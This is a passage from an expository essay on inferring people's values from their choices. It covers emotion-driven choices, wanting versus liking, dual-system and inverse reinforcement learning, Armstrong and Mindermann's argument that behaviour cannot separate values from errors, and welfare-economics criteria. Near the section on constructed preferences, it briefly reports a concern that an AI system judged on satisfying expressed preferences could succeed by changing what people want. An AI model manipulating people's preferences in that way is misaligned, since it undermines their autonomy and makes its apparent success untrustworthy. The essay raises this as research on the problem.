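Assuming that extra money matters less to her as the amount grows doesn't explain her choices, because *C* is already whatever $50 is worth to her. Assuming that she exaggerates small chances doesn't explain them either if she exaggerates both chances by the same factor, because the factor cancels. Under the Boltzmann model, random error can bring her choices at 1% close to an even split, but not past it.

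Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that the weight people give a probability depends on how much feeling the outcome evokes. Suppose a woman values a kiss at $40 and can choose either the kiss or $50. When both are certain, she takes the money. Now suppose each has a 1% chance, which she treats as 5% for the kiss and 2% for the money. The kiss then counts as $2 and the money as $1, so she chooses the chance of a kiss.

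An observer who saw only one kind of choice would badly misjudge how strongly a person prefers the kiss. Suppose one person chose the kiss at these two rates, and the observer assumed a β of 0.1 per dollar. Her choices between certain outcomes imply that the kiss is worth about $44, and her choices at a 1% chance imply about $900. Fitting both sets together, with equal numbers of each, still gives about $44 and wrongly predicts an even split at 1%.

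However, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large replication project, put the same choice to 7,218 people and did not find the reversal. In that sample, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%, a small shift in the opposite direction. The original experiment had compared two groups of only 20, each made up of different people, so it had not shown anyone reversing a preference. The contradiction in the four steps remains, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that people choose this way.

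Other experiments also support the general idea. Makani and colleagues (2024) describe a study from 2014 in which Swiss students said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss or diarrhoea. The researchers used each student's prices to construct matching choices, some about side effects and some about money. Someone who fully weighed her options would make the same choices in both cases, but according to Makani and colleagues, such studies find that people choose less well when the outcomes evoke strong feelings. So the price a person puts on an outcome may not predict what she does when that outcome is a risk.

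Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argue that people respond steadily to the amount of something when they value it by calculation, but much less when they value it by feeling. A replication supported this for music books compared with cash, but the effect was very small, and FORRT's replication atlas lists the replication as mixed.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting a reward, the pull towards it, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. In 1989, they and Isabel Venier studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in part of their brains. The rats no longer fed themselves, but they made the usual facial expressions of pleasure when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. An observer who relied on the rats' choices would have concluded that sugar was worth nothing to them.

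People can show a milder version of this split between wanting and liking. Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv reported in 2010 that people who had failed to win a prize would pay more to get it than people who had won, yet were more likely to trade it away once they had it. Choice follows wanting, so more bids would only have measured wanting more precisely. What people do afterwards, such as keeping, using or returning a product, is better evidence of liking. But liking is only part of what people value, since someone may be glad to have run a marathon they didn't enjoy.

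### Whether to subtract the feeling

Even if an observer knows exactly how much a feeling contributed to a choice, it is disputed whether the observer should remove that contribution before inferring values.

The argument for removing the influence of feelings when inferring a person's values from her choices has three premises: feelings respond to things that don't matter to her, they often prevail when they conflict with her judgement, and her judgement is then the better guide to her values. Loewenstein and colleagues give evidence for the first two. Feelings depend on how vivid or immediate a danger is. Many people dread plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but hardly worry about car accidents. People with anxiety disorders avoid situations even though, in the words of one researcher, they are "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". No experiment of this kind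 can establish the third premise, because it is about what should count as her values.

The argument for keeping the feeling is that it carries information about what she values. According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions learned from experience guide deliberation by marking options as good or bad. The best-known evidence comes from a card game in which two of four decks pay well but lose money overall. In a 1997 study by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, healthy players began to sweat when about to choose a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks, before they could explain why. Patients with damage to part of the front of the brain did neither. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite experiments in which people made worse choices after systematically listing pros and cons.

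Critics dispute what the card game shows. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start, and similar patients then played about as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may have been unlearning a first impression. These objections weaken the idea that bodily feelings supply knowledge a person otherwise lacks. They are less of a problem for the argument for keeping feelings, because a feeling can be evidence of what a person values even if the person could also have put that value into words.

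Both sides can accept that feelings sometimes inform and sometimes mislead, but they disagree about what an observer should do when it isn't clear which is happening. One possible test is to tell the chooser where her feeling probably came from and see whether she changes her mind. The idea comes from research that Loewenstein and colleagues review, in which feelings had less effect on people's judgements, or none, once people attributed them to an irrelevant source, though not every study has found this effect.

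A woman drives 800 kilometres because she is terrified of flying. Driving is slower and more dangerous, so an observer who assumes that she weighs time and the true risks will conclude that she loves driving or doesn't mind danger. Subtracting her fear gives more believable values, but it leaves out the two hours of terror she would suffer on a plane, however safe the flight. The observer should correct her estimate of the crash risk but still count the terror as a reason for her not to fly. If she has paid for a course to overcome her fear, that is good evidence that she would rather be without it.

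Disgust at a harmless act is harder. In Klein and colleagues' data, how easily contamination disgusted people was weakly related to whether they saw anything wrong with couples kissing in public. Suppose a man votes to ban kissing in parks, and can't name anyone it harms. He may have mistaken a reaction to germs for a moral view, or he may hold a value about public behaviour that he can't justify. If he learns where his disgust probably comes from and still votes for the ban, there is no obvious further fact that would settle the matter. (Whether his value should bind anyone else is a separate question.)

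A widow leaves her savings to the hospice where her husband died, though she accepts that another charity would do more good with the money. If an observer treated her grief as a bias and corrected for it, the money would go elsewhere, which seems plainly wrong. Her grief involves no false belief, and it is part of caring about him. The observer might reasonably ask her again after a year, but a different choice then wouldn't mean that the first one misrepresented her values.

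### Two reward functions in one person

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, turned the argument for subtraction into an algorithm. The model gives each person two reward functions, one for fast, automatic reactions (system 1) and one for slow deliberation (system 2). In the main example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the kale is worth 0 and 1. Resisting the donut takes self-control, which costs her ψ for each unit of system 1 reward she gives up. She picks the option with the highest value of

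system 2 reward − ψ × (system 1 reward given up)

The donut scores −1 and the kale scores 1 − ψ, so she eats the donut if ψ is above 2.

If ψ is 3, a single reward function that gives the donut 2 and the kale 1 fits her choice perfectly, so an observer who only sees her choose snacks to eat at once can't detect two systems. Choices about later snacks can reveal them, because the model discounts system 1's rewards more steeply. If system 1's rewards keep 60% of their value per step and system 2's keep 99%, she will choose kale for tomorrow as long as ψ is below 3.3. With a ψ of 3, she eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, and no fixed reward function with ordinary discounting can explain both choices.

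Peysakhovich simulated such a dieter on a grid that contained both snacks. She ate the donut if she started close to it, but from further away she detoured around it to reach the kale. The observer had 50 walks from each starting square and knew the true discount factors. Standard IRL still inferred that she valued donuts. Acting on that inference would have meant offering her a donut rather than nothing, which would have left her worse off by system 2's measure. The dual-system method correctly inferred that only system 1 favoured donuts.

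That success depended on which version of the model the observer assumed. In the first version, the cost of walking past the donut takes into account that she will resist it later, and in the second it doesn't. An observer who wrongly assumed the first version still ranked her preferences correctly, but one who wrongly assumed the second did no better than standard IRL. The observer also had to know the true discount factors, which real observers seldom do.

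The method's most important assumption is that system 2's rewards are the person's true values. Her choices can show that one set of rewards fades faster with delay, but not which set she should live by. The assumption is natural for a dieter but much less so for the widow, whose considered, long-term plan itself expresses her grief.

An observer can predict the dieter's next snack without any of this, using a reward function that includes the pull of the donut. Prediction is the only one of the four aims that can be achieved reliably when feeling guides choice, and only while the situation evokes the same feelings. Asking people about those feelings can improve prediction. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) found in three studies that people's feelings about their options, the outcomes and their starting point predicted their risky choices. The dieter's ranking of her options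 can change with a delay of one day, and estimates of the strength of her preferences are even less stable. What she would endorse on reflection depends on whether her feelings count as values or errors, and the observer has to decide that on grounds other than her behaviour.

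## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from errors

Whether the dieter's craving for a donut counts as a value or an error is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can show which parts of it express a person's values and which are mistakes. Their argument has four steps:

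1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns her rewards into actions, biases included.
2. Many combinations of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour.
3. Looking for the simplest combination doesn't help, because some absurd ones are about as simple as any that fit.
4. The observer therefore needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as value and what counts as error that behaviour alone cannot test.

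The observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more behavioural data would not solve the problem.

### Five accounts of one cyclist

Suppose the cyclist always takes the flat road on ordinary mornings. When there are roadworks, she takes the hill road from Tuesday to Friday but still takes the flat road on Mondays. The table gives five accounts of her, and all of them predict her choices perfectly.

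| Account | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Each minute costs her 1 and the climb costs her 10 | She takes the better road, but overlooks roadworks on Mondays |
| Fully rational | 1 for whichever road she actually takes that morning, 0 for the other | She takes the road with the higher reward |
| Reward-free | Nothing, since every road is worth 0 | She follows the pattern above whatever the rewards are |
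| Reward-reversing | −1 for whichever road she actually takes, 0 for the other | She takes the road with the lower reward |
| Common sense reversed | Each minute gains her 1 and the climb gains her 10 | She takes the worse road, but overlooks roadworks on Mondays |

An adviser who accepts the common-sense account will remind her about roadworks on Mondays. The fully rational account implies that she wants to sit in the roadworks, so the adviser should not intervene. Advice could not make her better or worse off under the reward-free account, while either reversed account implies that she needs protecting from her own choices.

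### Testing the argument

It is easy to prove that many combinations of reward function and planner fit a person's behaviour. For any reward function, we can imagine a planner that ignores it and produces what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Anyone who acts on her behalf without assuming something about her planner takes a large risk, because whatever they do, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

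Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, each absurd account is at most slightly more complex than the simplest account that fits the person's behaviour. Adding a short instruction to the simplest account's program, to run the planner on the reward function, gives a program for her behaviour. Another short instruction turns that behaviour into one of the absurd accounts, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does.

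Absurd accounts of a person's values can be much shorter than the behaviour they explain, just as a reward function can. A dislike of travel time and climbing could explain her choices on every road in the county. A program can compute what someone with those dislikes would do, then output that she values doing exactly that.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the fully rational, reward-free and reward-reversing accounts. But an account that is reward-free in some situations and fully rational in the rest could still meet this requirement.

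Under the usual simplicity prior, however, each extra bit of program halves an account's probability. If the two minus signs in the reversed common-sense account add ten bits, the original is about a thousand times as probable. The argument therefore depends on the common-sense account being clearly longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove.

Their reason is that a sensible account of a person contains information that her behaviour doesn't. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to define what counts as rational, which people disagree about. This seems right for real people, though nobody has measured it. A programming language could make the sensible account very short, but its designer would have built the normative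 assumption into it.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their conclusion to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a similar puzzle the easy goal inference problem. An observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

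A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her but not improve on her. Improving on her requires identifying which parts of her behaviour to discard, and more accurate prediction does not help with that. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He thinks a simple one may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

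Economists face the same trade-off. Rawat and Rust point out that a model can summarise past behaviour without assuming that people are rational, but economists can't then use it to tell whether a new policy would make people better off. They cite a study of Danish car owners by Gillingham and colleagues, which found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising it on petrol would benefit most citizens. That finding depends on treating people's car purchases as evidence of what was best for them.

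Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why a model can predict well and still be wrong about values. Values are a latent variable, so the observer never sees them and has to infer them through a model. If the model is wrong, the variable it labels "utility" may not be the person's utility. In Steinhardt's example, shoppers want cold drinks on warm days, but the observer has no record of the temperature. The observer may attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather, or conclude that the shoppers hardly care which drink they get.

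An observer may be very wrong about a person's values and still predict nearly all of their choices. Suppose a student revises every evening for 60 days and stops on the day after her exam. An observer who thinks she revises for pleasure predicts 60 of the 61 evenings correctly.

Steinhardt suggests judging inferred values by how well they predict behaviour in many different situations, including ones unlike the original data. This test would expose the mistake about the student as soon as she had no exam coming up. Steinhardt concedes that it is less clear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes most of those situations. The test also can't distinguish between the five accounts of the cyclist, because they all predict her behaviour correctly in every situation.

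### Learning a person's biases from many tasks

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an observer could learn a person's biases from data instead of assuming them. It assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so what the observer learns about her planning in one task carries over to the next. This rules out accounts that invent a new planner for each task, but not the reversed accounts, since a person could choose against her own values in every task. The paper therefore also assumes either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows her rewards in some of the tasks.

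The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged where their moves would take them, or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also made random Boltzmann errors. The researchers used a neural network to model the planner, then calculated how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

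| How the network modelled people's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from perfect rationality | 86% |
| Learned it, with no such starting point | 3% |

The version with no starting point was useless at inferring rewards, but it predicted behaviour better than the version that started from rationality. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72% of her moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the other version. It obtained the same 3% of the possible reward for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the network had put nearly everything about their behaviour into the planner, as in the reward-free account.

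Learning the planner also lost some reward when the person was perfectly rational. In that case, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the learned networks stayed below 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their averages are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation, which assumed rationality, averaged only 72% over all 12 kinds of people, because it failed almost completely on those whose only error was Boltzmann noise.

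Both successful versions relied on a normative assumption. One assumed that people are close to rational. The other used known rewards, which moves the assumption to the tasks where someone has already decided what the person wants. That may be a good place for it, because few would dispute that someone paid for each correct answer is trying to answer correctly. But she may have different biases in other tasks, and Shah and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks.

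### Looking inside, and asking

An observer might do better by examining how a person reached her choice, because exactly opposite reward functions can lead to the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want him to win because she is trying to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

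If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards, and called because the estimate was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If we saw that she estimated it from Bob's manner, and called because the estimate was below one half, we would conclude that she wanted Bob to win. Evidence of how she decided is useful, but to interpret it we need to know which signal in her brain represents her chance of winning.

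Even complete knowledge of the decision process may not be enough to separate an agent's values from its errors. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay that preceded the paper, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button.

The switch could be coercive brain surgery, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* points out that the agent's full program is compatible with all three. Decision times have a similar limit, because they can separate the strength of a preference from caution only if the observer assumes that drift measures value.

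The obvious alternative is to ask the cyclist. Suppose she arrives late on a Monday and says that she forgot the roadworks and wishes she had taken the hill. Her statement is more behaviour, so the absurd accounts can cover it too. On the fully rational account, she values saying that she regrets her choice. Most people would consider the matter settled by what she says, but to treat her words as evidence, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

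People's judgements of their own rationality also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An observer who asks people about their own rationality must therefore still make a normative assumption about which of their judgements to trust. This seems the best place to make that assumption, because nearly everyone already gives some weight to what people say about their own mistakes, and the person can object when the observer gets her wrong.

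### Caution, habit and ignored options

The same question arises for the parameters of a decision process, even when an observer has estimated them correctly. In the earlier example of a person whose two options differ in value by 0.5, doubling her evidence threshold raised her share of better choices from 73% to 88% but added 2.1 units of time to each choice. The higher threshold gains her about 0.075 in value per choice, so it is worthwhile only if she values a unit of her time at less than about 0.035.

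An observer who assumes that a slow chooser set her evidence threshold sensibly will infer that she places little value on her time, and leave her alone. One who thinks she dithers out of habit will try to hurry her. The two observers can agree on every choice she makes and how long each one takes. Increasing the penalty for delay would give them some evidence, since someone who dithers out of habit is less likely to speed up. But a person may also refuse to hurry, whatever the penalty, because she values thoroughness for its own sake.

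Ignoring an option can likewise be an oversight or a settled priority. The cyclist has never noticed the riverside path, while a vegetarian skips the meat dishes on a menu because she decided long ago not to eat them. Pointing out the ignored option usually tells the two apart, because the vegetarian won't change her order. This test fails for a former gambler who walks home by a route that avoids the betting shop. If someone points out the shop, he may well go in, even though his route was better evidence of what he wants.

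### Two answers from welfare economics

Economists who judge policies for people with biases have to make a normative assumption at some point. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing at people's underlying motives. They count one option as better than another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices conflict, they accept that neither option counts as better.

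Suppose a woman will pay at most $8 for some headphones after seeing a low number, and at most $14 after seeing a high one. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the number as an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that affects her choice but not what is good for her. By their criterion, she is better off buying the headphones at $5 and not buying them at $20. The criterion doesn't determine which is better at prices between $8 and $14.

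They also allow an observer to leave out choices that a person made under a false impression of her options because her attention, memory or forecasts failed. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The observer shouldn't infer that these visitors don't mind being hit by a car, and should count only the choices they make when they notice the traffic. Similarly, if a simple test shows that the cyclist doesn't know about the roadworks on Mondays, the observer can leave out her Monday choices and conclude that the hill road is better whenever there are roadworks.

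This doesn't settle the dieter's conflict, because she understands her options both when she orders kale for tomorrow and when she eats a donut today. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting her decide which of the two choices to respect. But she would have to decide in advance, as she did with the kale, so her answer would not be neutral. Anyone who doubted that answer would need her to make a further choice about it, and so on without end.

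A criterion that never overrules consistent choices also has two practical weaknesses. The first is that, taken literally, it can't rank the roads for a cyclist who takes the flat road on four ordinary mornings out of five, because she sometimes takes the other. This may matter less than it seems, since *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* found that two criteria of this type usually left little ambiguity in standard laboratory and field data. The second, more serious weakness is that people can be consistently wrong. Someone who never notices the riverside path never chooses it, so the criterion will rank it last unless the observer has other evidence that she overlooked it.

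Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, infer preferences through a model of the decision process. In one of their examples, adapted here to a menu, a woman always reads the desserts in alphabetical order: apple pie, brownie, cheesecake. On Mondays she orders cheesecake if there is any, and otherwise apple pie. On Fridays she orders apple pie if there is any, and otherwise cheesecake. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rank apple pie against cheesecake.

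Now assume that she is a satisficer whose standard changes from day to day, and who picks the best dessert if none meets it. On Mondays she passes over the apple pie, so it must fall below her standard, and she then picks something she likes better. On Fridays her standard is lower, and she stops at the apple pie because it comes first. The model therefore implies that she prefers cheesecake, which we could not infer from her conflicting choices alone.

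A model of the choice process can imply that a person prefers A to B even when she always ranks B above A. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options twice, as C, B, A, D and as D, B, A, C, putting B above A both times. Suppose that whenever she wrongly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them in her true ranking. Only two true rankings could then have produced both reports (C, A, B, D and D, A, B, C), and both put A above B.

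That pattern of error is artificial, and an observer would need strong evidence for it before telling someone that she prefers what she has twice ranked lower. Rubinstein and Salant stress that data can refute such models, because sometimes no true ranking fits. But a model that fits may still be wrong about her values. The woman with the desserts may like apple pie more on Fridays. Rubinstein and Salant assume that the day doesn't matter to her welfare, while Bernheim and Rangel must decide which conditions are irrelevant and which choices to leave out. Both approaches need a normative assumption, but Bernheim and Rangel's approach involves fewer claims about her mental processes and provides fewer answers.

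### Preferences that may not be there

All of this assumes that a person has values for the observer to find, which is the first step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists for assuming that a rational agent with consistent preferences lies beneath each person's errors. Christiano similarly thinks that progress in cognitive science is less likely to reveal what people really want than to show that the question was not well defined.

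On this view, people often construct preferences when they need them. Tan and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic, whether as a description of people, as something to learn from behaviour, or as a standard for what AI should do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. If this is right, an observer who insists on one reward function will sometimes report a preference that doesn't exist. The woman with the headphones may have no true price between $8 and $14, only the price she stated because of the last number she saw.

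The strongest reply is that constructed preferences are not arbitrary. Her price varies only within a range, and her choices outside it are consistent. Students who rated snacks before choosing between them mostly chose the one they had rated higher, even when hurried. An observer can report what stays the same across settings and make no claim about the rest. Bernheim and Rangel show that as someone's choices become less inconsistent, their criterion approaches the standard economic one, so an observer who allows for constructed preferences loses little if the person's preferences turn out to be stable.

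A harder worry to answer is that an observer may help construct the preferences it records. Telling the cyclist about the riverside path gives her information she would probably want. Showing her an advert for an electric bicycle every morning might make her want one, and her purchase alone wouldn't show whether the advert had informed her or worn her down. *Constructive Alignment* warns that an AI system judged only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed by changing what they want. To distinguish informing from manipulating, the observer has to make an assumption about which influences a person would accept, and it can't get that assumption from how the person behaves afterwards.

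## Methods that infer the decision process together with the values

Behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, but an observer can state an assumption about errors openly and build it into a statistical model. Several families of methods do this in the same way. They specify how probable the observed behaviour would be under each combination of values and decision process, then infer both together with Bayes' rule:

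P(values, process | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, process) × P(values) × P(process)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood. The other two are priors, the probabilities the observer assigns before seeing any behaviour. The normative assumption consists of the observer's choices about which parameters to call values, which processes to include, and what prior probability to give each one.

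### One step of Bayes' rule

A canteen serves chips with lunch unless the customer asks for salad. Over ten lunches, a woman takes chips six times and salad four times. An observer assumes that she chooses by drift-diffusion with a threshold of 1, and that either salad or chips is better for her by 0.5. The observer also considers two starting points for her evidence, either midway between the thresholds or, because chips are the default, halfway from there to the threshold for chips. The last column of the table gives the product of the probabilities of her ten choices, in ten-thousandths.

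| What she prefers | Where the evidence starts | Chance of salad at each lunch | Probability of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Midway | 73% | 1.1 |
| Salad | Closer to chips | 46% | 11.2 |
| Chips | Midway | 27% | 8.0 |
| Chips | Closer to chips | 10% | 0.6 |

Suppose the observer initially thinks the two preferences are equally likely and gives the head start a prior probability of 10%. The total for salad is then 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 11.2, or about 2.1, and the total for chips is about 7.3. The observer concludes that the woman prefers chips, with only a 22% chance that she prefers salad. A higher prior on the head start reverses this conclusion. The chance that she prefers salad rises to 59% with a prior of 50%, and to 89% with a prior of 90%.

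More lunches would resolve the uncertainty only because the observer considered so few possibilities. If she prefers chips by 0.09 and her evidence starts midway, she takes salad 46% of the time, exactly as often as a second woman who prefers salad by 0.5 but whose evidence starts closer to chips. The observer could not tell the two women apart by their choices, however many lunches they had with the same default. Making salad the default would reveal the difference, because the second woman would then take salad 90% of the time, while the first would still take it 46% of the time.

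### False beliefs and temptation

The simplest method assumes a fixed decision process and infers only the values. *The Child as Econometrician* uses it to explain how young children work out what other people like, on the assumption that people pick the option with the greatest subjective utility. Preschoolers can infer a preference when someone picks one kind of toy more often than random draws from the box would produce. Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp call this kind of reasoning inverse decision-making, and *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites their work as validating the approach with adults in more complex settings. This is evidence of how people interpret each other's choices, not of whether they interpret them correctly.

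Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the observer infer a person's beliefs and self-control along with her preferences. Each hypothetical person the observer considers has a utility for every place she might eat, beliefs about which places are open, some random noise in her choices, and a discount rate *k*. She values a reward *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1 per day, she takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), and will change her mind when the thirtieth day comes. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, but a sophisticated planner does and may take a longer route to avoid temptation.

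The algorithm tries a grid of values for all these parameters, calculates how probable the observed walk is under each combination, and weights the combinations accordingly. In one example, a woman heads for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. The method infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

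In another example, someone eats donuts twice and eats at the café once, after a detour that avoids a donut shop. The method gives a 59% probability that the café is her real preference, while a model without inconsistent discounting infers that she prefers donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought that she preferred the café. That is only 27 people, which is weak evidence that the method matches how most people reason. A second experiment, with 120 people, is more convincing. Participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of a detour or a lapse. In a third experiment, people without this background more often explained the same walks by false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

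These people were all judging a fictional walker, so the method's inferences could not be checked against real values. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement. They also treat the undiscounted utilities as the walker's preferences, a normative assumption much like the one the dual-system method makes about the dieter.

### Planning that stops early

People can also settle for a worse outcome because it is hard to work out how to reach the better one. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but to the blue one when finding the orange star's route takes more search, even if that route isn't longer. The Boltzmann model can't explain the switch, because neither star has changed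 in value.

In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people who search only so far, act on a partial plan and then plan again. An observer with such a model can infer a goal even from a plan that failed. Jacob and colleagues also infer how long the person searches, which they call her inference budget. The probability of an action is then

P(action) = [sum of P(b) × P(action | values, b) over all budgets b]

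Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a 20-step search also produces the answers that all shorter searches would give. The observer can therefore run only the longest search, which is faster than planning afresh for every budget.

Jacob and colleagues tested this method on five simulated agents, which searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly but predicted only 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards, but some may have occurred because the agents moved partly at random. If the researchers are right, an observer can accurately infer how far ahead someone plans and still be wrong about what she values.

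They also fitted the method to chess games between people. As expected, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. But the researchers had already fixed the value of each position, using a network trained on about six million human moves, so they tested only the inference of the decision process. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the 43.6 to 43.8% predicted by a rival model that varied a different part of the search. Because the model assumes that all players judge positions the same way, a player with unusually good judgement may appear to search for longer.

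### Good plans from wrong beliefs

Inverse rational control assumes that an agent plans well but is mistaken about its situation. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The animal overestimates how often food appears. In one box, for example, it assumes a probability of 0.2 per step when the true probability is 0.15.

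The algorithm starts with a guess about the animal's beliefs and costs, and uses it to work out what the animal probably thought was in each box at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the animal's actions more probable given those thoughts, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Wu and colleagues report that the algorithm recovered the simulated animal's rewards and its picture of the task.

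Beliefs and costs are hard to infer together because different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that food is worth 1, that the colours carry no information, and that the animal opens a box as soon as the chance of food exceeds the cost of pressing the button. An animal with a cost of 0.3 and the mistaken beliefs that Wu and colleagues used will reopen an emptied box after two steps, when it thinks the chance of food is 34%. An animal with a cost of 0.25 and correct beliefs will also reopen it after two steps, when the chance is 27%. Changing colours make the two easier to tell apart, because they create many more situations in which the animals might act differently. The observer also has to see everything the animal sees and know the structure of the task, and the algorithm can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

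*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework that covers most of these methods. An inverse planner finds the parameters of a planner that best reproduce observed behaviour. The researcher decides which parameters to fix as a standard of good behaviour and which to learn. For instance, one could fix what a doctor ought to care about and learn how flexible her decisions are, how optimistic her beliefs are or how well she tolerates surprise. This helps with inferring values because it makes the normative assumption explicit. However, an inverse planner returns the best fit in its class of models even when none fits well, so the fitted parameters need to be checked separately for how well they reproduce the behaviour.

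### Inferring costs from when people stop

All these methods require the observer to model what the person knows. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement for people who gather evidence and then decide, as in sequential sampling. The observer assumes that the person stopped gathering evidence at the best moment, and infers from her final choices how much she wanted to avoid mistakes and further sampling.

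Suppose a dealer inspects second-hand bicycles, half of which have a hidden fault. She checks each bicycle until she is ready to decide, then buys it or walks away. The observer learns whether each bicycle was sound and whether she bought it, for so many bicycles that the frequencies are exact. The observer doesn't know what she noticed, how reliable her checks are or how long she took. The observer must see her in at least two settings with different stakes, such as cheap and expensive bicycles. The share of faulty bicycles, the reliability of each check and the cost of checking must be the same in every setting. Suppose she decides correctly on 73% of cheap bicycles and 88% of expensive ones, and these rates are the same for sound and faulty bicycles.

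Optimal stopping implies two sets of inequalities. The first, called "no improving action switches", requires that whenever she takes an action *a*, no other action *b* would have been better on average:

[sum of P(x | a) × (reward of a in x − reward of b in x) over all states x] ≥ 0

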